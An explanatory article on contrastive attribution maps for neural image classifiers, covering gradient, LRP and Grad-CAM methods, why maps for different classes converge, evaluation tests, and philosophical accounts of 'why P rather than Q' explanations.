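# Contrastive attributions: explaining why a neural network chose one class rather than another

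## What is an attribution map for a class?

Suppose a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, and a neural network labels it "zebra" from a thousand possible classes. An attribution map gives each part of the picture a number for how much it contributed to the network's score for a class. Researchers usually display these numbers as a coloured overlay, so the maps are also commonly called saliency maps or heatmaps. The network also scores "elephant", so a user can request a second map for that class. The two maps often look nearly the same, although a user would expect the first to highlight the zebra and the second the elephant. A contrastive attribution instead explains why the network scored "zebra" higher than "elephant".

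### How a classifier scores an image

A classifier takes an input and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. A neural network classifier consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Most image networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, *s*) for a sum *s*, so negative sums become zero. A unit that outputs zero for an image contributes nothing to the layers above it.

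Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same small grid of weights at every position. Each layer therefore produces a set of feature maps, each a coarse picture that is bright wherever one pattern, such as a stripe or the edge of an ear, appears.

The last layer has one output per class. Its raw value for class *c* is the logit, $z_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

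$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If "zebra" has a logit of 12, "elephant" has 10, and every other class has a far lower logit, the probabilities of "zebra" and "elephant" are about 0.88 and 0.12. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. So a class's logit can rise without the class becoming more probable.

The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The target class is the one whose score the map explains, and the user can choose any class as the target. The predicted class may be wrong. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019), VGG16, a 16-layer network used in many of these experiments, ranked the correct class first for 69.63% of the test images.

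Most methods explain the logit and leave out the softmax. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) do this in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, and the photograph above is modeled on their photographs of zebras with elephants.

### How the maps are made

The simplest map uses the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, $\partial z_c / \partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the logit for class *c* changes when the value of pixel *i* changes slightly. Software computes it for all pixels at once in a backward pass. The pass begins with a starting vector that has a 1 for the target class's output and a 0 for every other output. It then works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights. ReLUs that were active for this image let the signal through, and those that were at zero block it. To get the elephant map instead of the zebra map, the user only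 has to move the 1. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients in this way to draw saliency maps for a given image and class.

A gradient measures how sensitive the class score $z_c$ is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity map marks stretches of empty street because motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score, even though the empty street is hardly evidence of a scooter. A linear classifier's score is the sum of the terms $x_i w_i$, so the natural contribution of pixel *i* is the whole term, while the sensitivity is only the weight $w_i$. Gradient times input extends this idea to deep networks by giving pixel *i* the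 value $x_i \, \partial z_c / \partial x_i$.

In a deep network this is only an approximation, and it can fail badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a miniature case with one input: *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). As *x* goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1 over the first half of the way and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input credits *x* with nothing, although no other input exists that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (for images, usually an all-black picture) to the actual input:

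$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the small example, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the distance travelled, 2, gives 1, which is the full increase in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the logit for the image and the logit for the baseline. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

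The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each input gets ½ if the baseline is (0, 0), but the second input gets everything if the baseline is (1, 0). Both answers are correct for their baselines. Integrated gradients therefore already compare two inputs, but explaining why a network chose "zebra" rather than "elephant" requires comparing two outputs for the same input, which the choice of baseline does not do.

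Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the logit as a fixed sum to share out. At the top, the target class's output holds relevance equal to its logit and all other outputs hold zero. Every unit then hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, according to what each of them contributed, until the relevance reaches the pixels. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the logit. Several sharing rules satisfy this condition. One that matters a great deal for contrastive methods is the z+ rule, which shares relevance only among positive contributions:

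$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^{+}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of lower unit *i*, $w_{ij}^{+}$ is its weight to upper unit *j* with negative weights set to zero, and *R* is relevance. Suppose a unit with relevance 4 receives contributions of 6, 2 and −3 from three units below. The z+ rule ignores the −3 and passes down 3, 1 and 0. The alpha-beta rule keeps negative contributions, so the map can show evidence against the class as well as for it. With the common setting of 2 for the positive side and 1 for the negative, the same unit passes down 6, 2 and −4, which still add up to 4. Gu and colleagues used the z+ rule everywhere except in the first layer, which needs a variant because pixel values can be negative.

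Grad-CAM works further up in the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between spatial detail and features that correspond to whole objects or their parts. Their method first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, the average gradient of the target logit over the map's *N* positions. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU to the sum:

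$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A feature map that responds to stripes should get a large weight when the target is "zebra" and a small or negative one when it is "elephant". The final ReLU sets negative weighted sums to zero, so the attribution map never shows evidence against the target class. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that positions with negative sums probably belong to other classes in the picture, and found that without the ReLU the maps sometimes spread beyond the target and located it less well. For VGG16, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the image.

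Perturbation methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how far the target class's score falls at each position. Related methods hide many random combinations of regions. Both require running the network many times for each map.

### How researchers test a map

Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so the tests are indirect. A masking test hides the parts of the image with the highest values on the map and measures how the output changes. If those parts mattered, the score of the target class should fall. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used an early form of the test in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They overwrote regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant, until they had replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. Gu and colleagues simplified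 this to a single patch. They found the highest point on the map, covered the 9-by-9 square around it with average pixel values from the dataset, ran the network again and recorded the drop in the score.

The choice of target class strongly affects what such a test can detect. The correct label of a photograph usually names its most conspicuous object, so a method that merely finds conspicuous objects, whatever the target, will do well when the target is the correct class. Iwana and colleagues saw this problem and also ran the test with the second most probable class as the target, which is much closer to the case of the elephant in a picture labelled "zebra".

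Both versions have the same weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a picture with altered pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. A comparison with randomly placed patches reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it.

The pointing game tests whether an attribution map locates objects of its class. Zhang, Lin and colleagues devised it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). They compute the map for a class that is present in the picture and find the map's highest point. The point counts as a hit if it lies on a labelled object of that class, and as a miss otherwise. The accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over classes.

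Some of the accuracy can be achieved without a map. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photo collection, and 27.7% on COCO, whose scenes are more crowded. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. On that subset, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% for VOC and 19.4% for COCO. The difficult subset is more relevant to a question about zebras and elephants. Gu and colleagues had the same problem with centred objects in ImageNet, the collection used to train the thousand-class networks. They made the game harder by scoring a larger share of the map than its single highest point.

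Even a hard pointing game depends on the assumption that the network relied on the object itself, when it may have relied on the surroundings. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a cabbage butterfly photograph, integrated gradients also mark pixels on the leaf. A map can be right to do that and still lose points. Sarpong and Commey object more generally that location tests do not separate agreement with human labels from faithfulness to the model. The masking test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, which is a good reason to use both kinds of test.

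### One map for two animals

Gu and colleagues ran LRP on VGG16 with photographs that contained both a zebra and an elephant. The maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were the same, and each showed both animals. When Iwana and colleagues used "zebra" as the target on similar photographs, their LRP maps also marked the other animals, along with parts of the background. Zhang and colleagues had published a similar case two years before Gu's group, in which the zebra stayed visible in their ordinary map for "elephant". Their backward pass effectively uses LRP's z+ rule, so the three results are less independent than they look.

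Methods other than LRP also have this problem. Selvaraju and colleagues described the maps that earlier pixel-gradient methods gave for different classes as "nearly identical", and illustrated this with a picture of a cat and a dog. They proposed Grad-CAM to fix this, and in that picture its map for the cat does highlight only the cat. But *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods, the group that includes Grad-CAM, still produce almost the same map for different labels, and that later refinements of Grad-CAM have not removed the overlap.

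Some overlap is legitimate, since savannah grass may well raise the logits of both animals and so belong in both maps. But if the elephant map also highlights the zebra, a user cannot tell which pixels bear on "elephant" in particular. The map for a class the network did not choose may be nearly a copy of the map for the class it chose.

Asking for "zebra rather than elephant" solves this problem only if the pixels that the contrast picks out affect the network's preference between the two classes. Two maps that merely look different are weak evidence of this, since subtracting one map from another produces a visible difference for almost any pair.

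## Why do maps for different classes look alike?

In a backward pass, the choice of target class changes only the starting vector. The image and the trained weights determine everything below it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the gradient of a ReLU network with *n* layers as a product of matrices, which comes to:

$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} = W_1^{\top} M_1\, W_2^{\top} M_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^{\top} M_{n-1}\, W_n^{\top} v_c$$

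Here $W_l$ holds the weights of layer *l*. The mask $M_l$ has a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that this image activates and a 0 for the rest. The last factor, $v_c$, is the starting vector. LRP uses different matrices, but they do not depend on the target class either. So two maps look alike when little of the difference between their starting vectors reaches the pixels.

How similar the maps for two classes are depends heavily on the attribution method. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, measured this similarity for VGG16 on 50 photographs. They ranked the pixels by the size of their attributions, once for the predicted class and once for the second-ranked class, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that the rankings agree completely. The correlation was 1.00 for the z+ rule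 and four other relevance rules, including a version of the alpha-beta rule with the usual setting of 2 and 1, and 0.76 for gradient times input. The measure ignores signs, so it treats a pixel that counts for one class and equally against the other as having the same attribution for both. The value of 0.76 may therefore overstate the similarity of the gradient times input maps.

Several mechanisms can produce this overlap. They need separate treatment, because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

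### Shared active units

Gu and colleagues offered an early diagnosis. They ran LRP on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, three standard ImageNet classifiers, and made four maps for each photograph: one for each of the three most probable classes, and one for ten classes that they drew at random from the top hundred. All four maps were almost identical. (The fourth began from ten classes at once, so it says less about any single unlikely class.)

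They first ruled out approximation error. One derivation of LRP's rules uses only the first-order terms of a Taylor expansion, and they proved that including all the higher-order terms leads to the same rules. They then attributed the similarity to the ReLU masks and the pooling switches, which the forward pass fixes before anyone picks a class. A max-pooling layer shrinks a feature map by keeping the largest value in each small window, and the backward pass sends all of that window's relevance to the unit that had the largest value. The other units in the window, like units that ReLU made inactive, receive nothing whatever the target class, so relevance always reaches the same units and, in the end, the same pixels.

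This explains where relevance can go, but not how much goes there. Suppose only two units are active. One class could send them relevance of 9 and 1, and another class 1 and 9. The maps would then be nearly opposite even though the masks were identical. Gu and colleagues allowed that the amounts may differ slightly between classes, but we still need to explain why they differ only slightly.

The plain gradient is a good test because it uses the same masks and switches. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found that it behaves differently, although Gu and colleagues thought their analysis covered it too. Using a trained VGG16 and a photograph of a tabby cat, Nie and colleagues drew maps for the highest logit and several others picked at random. The plain gradient map changed greatly from class to class,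 but the maps from two modified versions, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, hardly changed. Both versions set every negative signal to zero during the backward pass, but only guided backpropagation also keeps the ReLU masks.

The ReLU masks can't be the main cause, because one method with them responds to the class and one without them does not. The "nearly identical" pixel-gradient maps of a cat and a dog that Selvaraju and colleagues complained about fit this pattern, since they came from guided backpropagation. The pooling switches can't be sufficient either, because the plain gradient also passes through them.

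Shared units make maps for different classes overlap to some extent, as they should. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A network can be split into lower layers that extract features and upper layers that turn the features into scores. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no score computed from their features can depend on it, so a faithful map for any class should leave that pixel blank. When Binder and colleagues replaced the weights of VGG16 above layer 12 with random ones, the LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and the details of a face and a hat, and still left the lake and the grass mostly blank. Even a perfect method would therefore produce maps with some common structure, but a rank correlation of 1.00 means that the choice of class had no effect on how the pixels were ranked.

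### Convergence to a single map

Sixt and colleagues found a better explanation of why the z+ rule produces similar maps for different classes. The rule divides each unit's relevance into positive shares, so every matrix in its backward product contains only zeros and positive numbers. They proved that a long product of such matrices tends to a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same column.

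A small example shows how this happens. Take a network with two units in every layer. Each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to that unit's neighbour:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^5\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.505 & 0.495\\ 0.495 & 0.505\end{pmatrix}$$

Class A begins with all its relevance on the left unit, and class B with all of it on the right. One layer down, their maps are the columns of *A*, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), which are easy to tell apart. Class A's map becomes (0.58, 0.42) after two layers and (0.532, 0.468) after three. After five layers, the two maps are about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505). Each layer shrinks the gap between a map's two numbers to 40% of its size, so after VGG16's 16 layers it would be less than a millionth.

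The columns of a non-negative matrix can be drawn as arrows that all point into the positive quarter of the plane. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces them with positive mixtures of the old arrows. A mixture always lies between the arrows it combines, so the angle the arrows span can narrow but never widen.

The theorem has conditions. The matrices must approach a limit as the product grows longer, and in that limit no column may be zero and no two columns may be at right angles. The proof follows the widest angle between any two columns of the product. The cosine of this angle never falls from one step to the next and cannot exceed 1, so it must settle somewhere, and settling below 1 would require one of the excluded cases. The product then has the form $c\,\gamma^{\top}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. Applying it to any starting vector *v* gives

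$$c\,\gamma^{\top} v = (\gamma^{\top} v)\, c$$

The bracket is a single number, so the last layer can rescale the map $c$ or flip its sign, but cannot change which pixels stand out. Software usually rescales maps for display, which also removes the difference in strength.

Real networks have finite depth, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random positive matrices sized to match VGG16's layers, the columns of the product became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers slow convergence because each unit connects only to a small window of the layer below, so relevance takes several layers to spread across the image.

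Sixt and colleagues also measured convergence in trained networks, using 200 images. They propagated two random relevance vectors down from a high layer and recorded the cosine similarity between them at each layer. The two vectors stayed distinct under gradient times input and DeepLIFT. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every other method they tested on VGG16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, except that an alpha-beta rule with an unusually large weight on negative contributions converged less on VGG16. Even in a six-layer network, the z+ rule brought the median similarity to within a millionth of 1.

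This effect can make the maps for two classes almost identical. In one test, the z+ rule on VGG16 produced two maps for the same photograph, one explaining "Persian cat" and the other "King Charles spaniel". After both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the sum of the absolute differences between them (the L1 norm) was 0.000371.

They then ran a random-logit test, which compares the map for the correct class with the map for a class picked at random. They scored each pair with SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

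An SSIM score near 1 is strong evidence that the class has almost no influence on the map. A low score is much weaker evidence that the class matters, because noise alone can produce it, and gradients in deep ReLU networks are notoriously noisy. Binder and colleagues showed that SSIM contains a term for the covariance of the two maps, so two patches of unrelated noise get a very low score. They were criticising tests that randomise a network's weights, but the same calculation applies when the class changes.

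In a masking test, Gibaru and Nyiri blurred patches of the image in order of relevance, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and scored each method by the gap between the two curves. Gradient times input, the only one of their rules that responded much to the class, scored 0.053, compared with −0.001 for a random map and 0.431 for the z+ rule. The test used the predicted class, which favors the z+ rule, but the results give no reason to think the extra variation in the gradient maps is mostly evidence about the classes.

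Sixt and colleagues reject Gu's diagnosis, and their best evidence is an experiment with DeepLIFT. This method compares each unit's output with its output for a reference input, and tracks positive and negative contributions separately. Normally, the positive and negative contributions feed into each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods, which masks and pooling switches cannot explain.

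Negative numbers can keep the arrows from converging. If one entry in the example changes sign, the columns become (0.7, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.7). These are at right angles, and the columns of the product stay at right angles however many copies of the matrix one multiplies. But a few negative entries don't guarantee this. The alpha-beta rule has them in its usual setting but still converged.

Mixing rules helps only partly. One popular method uses a gradient-like rule in the final dense layers, where every unit connects to every unit below, and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG16, changing the class could then make whole regions of the map brighter or dimmer but could not bring out different details within them. That may be enough to separate a zebra from an elephant beside it, but hardly enough to separate two breeds of dog. On ResNet-50, which has a single dense layer,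 the maps still converged across the whole picture. Sixt and colleagues also argue that subtracting two converged maps, as contrastive LRP does, does not remove the underlying problem.

### What happens when negative terms disappear

The rank-1 theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, where the extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose an account that covers guided backpropagation as well as LRP's z+ rule. ("BP" stands for backpropagation.) They observe that all these methods drop terms from the ordinary backward pass in a way that pulls the result towards the activations of the layer below.

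In a network with a single hidden layer, a unit is active only if its weight vector points broadly in the same direction as the input. The gradient multiplies each active unit's weight vector by a positive or negative number and adds the results. Negative multipliers turn vectors away from the input. Without them, the remaining vectors all point broadly the same way as the input, and their sum resembles it. Zheng and colleagues proved that the map approximates the image when there are enough hidden units and the weights are random and favour no direction. Nie and colleagues had proved a similar result for guided backpropagation, under the narrower assumption of normally distributed weights.

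A further theorem describes how this resemblance carries from layer to layer. If the signal that reaches a layer already resembles that layer's activations, the map below it will resemble the input at least as closely as a map that began from a random signal. The theorem assumes that the units' weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long, which is nearly true of random networks and less true of trained ones. In a trained VGG16 the alignment was indeed weaker, and the maps kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it.

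Zheng and colleagues set out to explain why maps stay similar when a network's weights are randomly changed, but their explanation also extends to a change of class. Switching classes means applying a different set of last-layer weights to the same features. If the backward pass mostly reconstructs the parts of the image that activated the network, it will produce nearly the same map for either class.

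They present one experiment as a challenge to the rank-1 theorem, which they read as predicting that no change to the upper layers should matter. They removed most of the weights in those layers instead of randomising them, for example keeping only 0.25% of a dense layer's input units, and the maps lost much of their content. This objection is weaker than it looks, because setting most weights to zero tends to produce zero columns and columns at right angles, the cases that Sixt and colleagues excluded. The experiment shows that convergence depends on the weights, which is already a condition of the theorem.

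Zheng and colleagues also tested a rival explanation from Binder and colleagues, who had argued that strongly active units dominate the output under almost any weights. If one group of units has outputs at least ten times those of an equally large group, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger under random weights. Zheng and colleagues therefore began the backward pass from only the strongest tenth of the active units in a layer, and then from only the weakest tenth. The two results differed when the pass began at a low layer, but not when it began at a high one. Strong activations cannot be what makes the maps alike if the weakest ones lead to the same map. Convergence also predicts this result, and the two theories are closer than the dispute suggests, since both trace the problem to the loss of negative terms.

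### Similar classes have similar weights

Grad-CAM does not use the z+ rule and stops at a late layer, so a long chain of non-negative matrices cannot be its problem. Its maps can still coincide, for a reason that Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, set out. In many modern networks, the last step averages each feature map over all its positions and multiplies the averages by the class's weights:

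$$z_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k\Big) + b_c$$

The gradient of $z_c$ with respect to any cell of feature map *k* is then $w_k^c/N$. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average of these gradients, which is also $w_k^c/N$. So for every class, Grad-CAM adds up the same feature maps, weighted in proportion to that class's last-layer weights. If two classes have nearly the same weights, their maps must be nearly the same.

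Their example is a photograph of a blue grosbeak, which has a blue body like another species, the grandala, but wings of a different colour. Grad-CAM's maps for the two species were nearly identical and centred on the body. To see why, using invented numbers, suppose one feature map responds to blue plumage and another to the grosbeak's wing colour. Their weights are 5 and 1 for "grosbeak" and 5 and −1 for "grandala". The two features have values 4 and 0 on the body, and 1 and 2 on the wing. The grosbeak map is then 20 on the body and 7 on the wing, and the grandala map is 20 and 3. Both maps are brightest on the body, which looks alike in the two species, and much dimmer on the wing, which distinguishes them.

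Both maps are correct, because blue plumage raises both logits. Any part of the weights that all classes share also affects every logit equally, so it can appear in every map even though it doesn't change the softmax probabilities. A map for one logit shows what raises that logit, not what separates it from the others, so *Finer-CAM* keeps the method but applies it to the difference between logits.

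This mechanism explains less about why the maps for the zebra and the elephant look alike. The similarity between final-layer weights was low on average across all classes, and only certain pairs had similar weights. The mechanism should matter most for pairs that people also find hard to tell apart.

The test in *CASE* probably includes many such pairs. It compares the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the two most probable classes and checks whether the typical overlap is below one half. Grad-CAM failed this rather lenient test on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt, and passed only on DenseNet-201. But most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so the two most probable classes will often be competing labels for that object, and both maps should then highlight it. The random-logit test is easier to interpret because the other class is usually unrelated.

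The result also depends on the layer. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 when it used the last convolution, and failed when it used the normalisation layer just before the classifier. *CASE* attributes this to sparse activity, because fewer than 20 channels (feature maps) were active per class at the convolution, against around a thousand at the normalisation layer. With few active channels, a change of weights can shift the map more easily. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because each convolution of this kind in DenseNet-201 produces only 32 channels. Those channels are also only a small part of the classifier's input, so maps from that layer differ more between classes but leave out most of the evidence.

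### Detectors that are switched off

The remaining cause affects even the plain gradient. A gradient describes what happens under very small changes to this particular image, and the units that would recognise the unchosen class may be inactive. Suppose the logit for "elephant" includes a term from one ReLU unit that detects trunks:

$$3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2)$$

Here *t* is the strength of the trunk pattern in the image. The trunk is behind tall grass, so *t* is only 1.5. The unit's output is zero, and so is its gradient, because a slightly clearer trunk would still leave the output at zero. The trunk pixels therefore receive no signal through this unit, even though removing the grass would raise *t* to 4 and increase the logit by 6.

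Other methods also assign zero through this unit. Gradient times input multiplies by the same zero gradient. LRP gives the unit no relevance because it contributed nothing to the layer above. Integrated gradients with a black baseline follow *t* from 0 to 1.5, and the unit stays off throughout. Covering the trunk with a patch would not change the logit through this unit either. The zero is correct in the sense that the half-hidden trunk added nothing to the score, but it is a poor answer for a user who wants to know why the network did not choose "elephant".

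When the detectors for a class's distinctive features are inactive, its map looks more like the maps for other classes. In a picture dominated by a zebra, the "elephant" logit still has some value, which comes from whatever units are active, such as those for grass, hide and four legs. Many of those units respond to the zebra, so the elephant map consists largely of evidence that the two animals share. The effect should be strongest when the elephant is faint, partly hidden or absent, and weaker when a large elephant stands in plain view and its detectors are active.

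Another measurement by Gibaru and Nyiri shows that the gradient describes the network only for very small changes to the input. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The logits barely moved, yet about 176 of VGG16's 13.6 million ReLUs switched on or off, and the position of the maximum changed in 2,785 pooling windows. The gradient-times-input map shifted by 1.5%, while the z+ map shifted by 0.06%. The gradient's sensitivity to the class comes with sensitivity to changes that hardly affect the output.

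Contrasting two logits does not activate any new units. Explaining "zebra rather than elephant" uses the same image, and therefore the same masks, as explaining either class alone, so the inactive trunk detector contributes zero to both scores and to their difference.

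## What is a contrastive explanation, and does it help people?

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is an alternative that did not. When a user asks why a network scored "zebra" above "elephant", the foil is "elephant". Philosophers and psychologists developed this idea to understand how people explain everyday events, well before anyone applied it to neural networks.

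The usual argument for using contrastive explanations in AI is that people already ask why one thing happened rather than another, so a contrastive explanation should help them more than an ordinary one. There is a good deal of support for the claim that people ask questions this way, but showing that contrastive explanations help more requires experiments with people, and hardly any such experiments have used contrastive attribution maps.

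### Contrast classes

Bas van Fraassen made the idea widely known in *The Scientific Image* (1980), a book on the philosophy of science. One of his examples is the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The asker may want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than another fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. "He was hungry" explains why he did not give it back, but not why he chose an apple. The wording is the same in both cases, but the asker has a different set of alternatives in mind. Van Fraassen called this set the contrast class, and a good answer must favour the fact over the other members of that class.

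"Favour" is hard to define exactly, but an explanation has to cite something that makes the fact more probable, relative to the alternatives, than it would otherwise be. Van Fraassen considered Bengt Hansson's proposal that an answer is good if, given the answer, the fact is more probable than the alternatives are on average. But nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by this test the vitamin explains the recovery even if people recover just as often without it.

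Some contrastive questions have no answer. For example, paresis is a late and fairly rare consequence of untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis rather than his brothers, we can answer that he had syphilis and they didn't. But we can't explain why he has it rather than the other members of his club, because they all had untreated syphilis too.

### The Difference Condition

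In *Contrastive Explanation*, Lipton (1990) proposed that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history that led to not-Q. He called this the Difference Condition.

Suppose Anna was late for work on Tuesday. A signal failure delayed every train that morning by half an hour. Anna took her usual 8:10, which normally gets her to work ten minutes early. Her colleague Ben took his usual 7:30 and still arrived on time.

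Anna was late on Tuesday only because she took the 8:10 train and there was a signal failure. Which of these explains her lateness depends on the foil, the alternative we compare it with. The signal failure explains why she was late on Tuesday rather than on Monday, since she took the 8:10 on both days. Her choice of train explains why she was late rather than Ben, since the signal failure delayed him too.

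Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, compares this to a controlled experiment, where a scientist looks for a cause among the differences between a case where the effect occurs and a similar case where it doesn't. He also gives a practical reason for asking contrastive questions. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of the causes would include many that also keep the car running, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally leaves those causes out. Similarly, a map for "elephant" that mostly marks evidence the elephant shares with the zebra does little to explain why the network chose "elephant" rather than "zebra".

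The Difference Condition improves on an earlier proposal by the philosopher David Lewis, who asked for a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis explained that he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. Lipton imagines that Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice. It would fail the Difference Condition because the Oxford invitation corresponds to it.

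### How people select causes

Psychologists came to a similar view by looking at which causes people mention. Cheng and Novick (1991) point out that investigators blame a plane crash on a faulty part, pilot error or wind shear, not on gravity, although no plane would crash without it. Gravity is only an enabling condition, and it acts equally on planes that land safely.

Hilton (1991) explains such omissions by the contrast. Crediting Germund Hesslow, Hilton argues that we cannot understand a causal question until we know which contrast it assumes. For example, someone might ask why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. The two countries had to be at war for this to happen, but they are also at war in the imagined alternative where the bomb is not dropped, so we treat the war as background. If the foil is North Korea instead, the same words express a different question.

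Psychologists disagree about how this selection works. Cheng and Novick ran two experiments to test their model against theories based on the rules of conversation and on what people consider normal.

Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, published in a journal in 2019) brought this work to the attention of AI researchers. Miller found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another (the foil), that they rarely expect a complete list of causes, and that causes satisfy them more than probabilities do. An attribution map that gives every pixel a number is very different from the short selection of causes people expect. But Miller surveyed research on how people explain things to each other, so the survey isn't direct evidence about attribution maps.

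Miller's later paper *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which shares its title with Lipton's, turns the Difference Condition into a formal definition using structural causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", which compares what happened with something that did not, from "Why P but Q?", which compares two situations that both occurred, such as Anna's journey and Ben's.

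The formal definition of a contrastive explanation is not settled. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) shows that Miller's definition inherits, and even amplifies, problems from the older, non-contrastive definition it builds on. The paper proposes two improved versions.

### Does the contrast add anything?

Temple (1988) argued in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* that contrastive questions are not special, because "why P rather than Q?" is equivalent to "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a single statement. *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions* spells out the version for larger contrast classes, which adds another "and not" for each further alternative. If Temple is right, explaining "zebra rather than elephant" only requires explaining why "zebra" came first and why "elephant" did not.

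Lipton argues against a simple version of this view, in which we explain P and then observe that P ruled out Q. This fails when P and Q could both have happened. For example, if Smith has paresis and Jones does not, Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting it. The simple version also makes the choice of foil irrelevant. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where Johnson and Williams do especially well and Christie does not. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why Johnson won rather than Williams. The simple version would give the same answer for both losers, because it explains only why Johnson won.

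A defender of Temple can reply that "not Q" needs its own explanation, and that this part does change with the foil. But the reduction then requires us to explain both halves of a contrast, and we can sometimes explain a contrast without being able to do that. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so Smith's syphilis is a poor explanation of why he developed it, but a good explanation of why he did rather than Jones, who never had syphilis. The dispute continues, and David-Hillel Ruben, Christopher Hitchcock and Michael Strevens are among the philosophers who have tried to analyse contrasts in ordinary terms.

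Neural networks are a more favourable case for Temple's view, because we can inspect every step of the computation. Anyone with a complete and correct account of both logits could work out the comparison. In practice, attribution maps are only approximate, and a user with two of them would have to subtract one coloured overlay from the other by eye.

### One image and two scores

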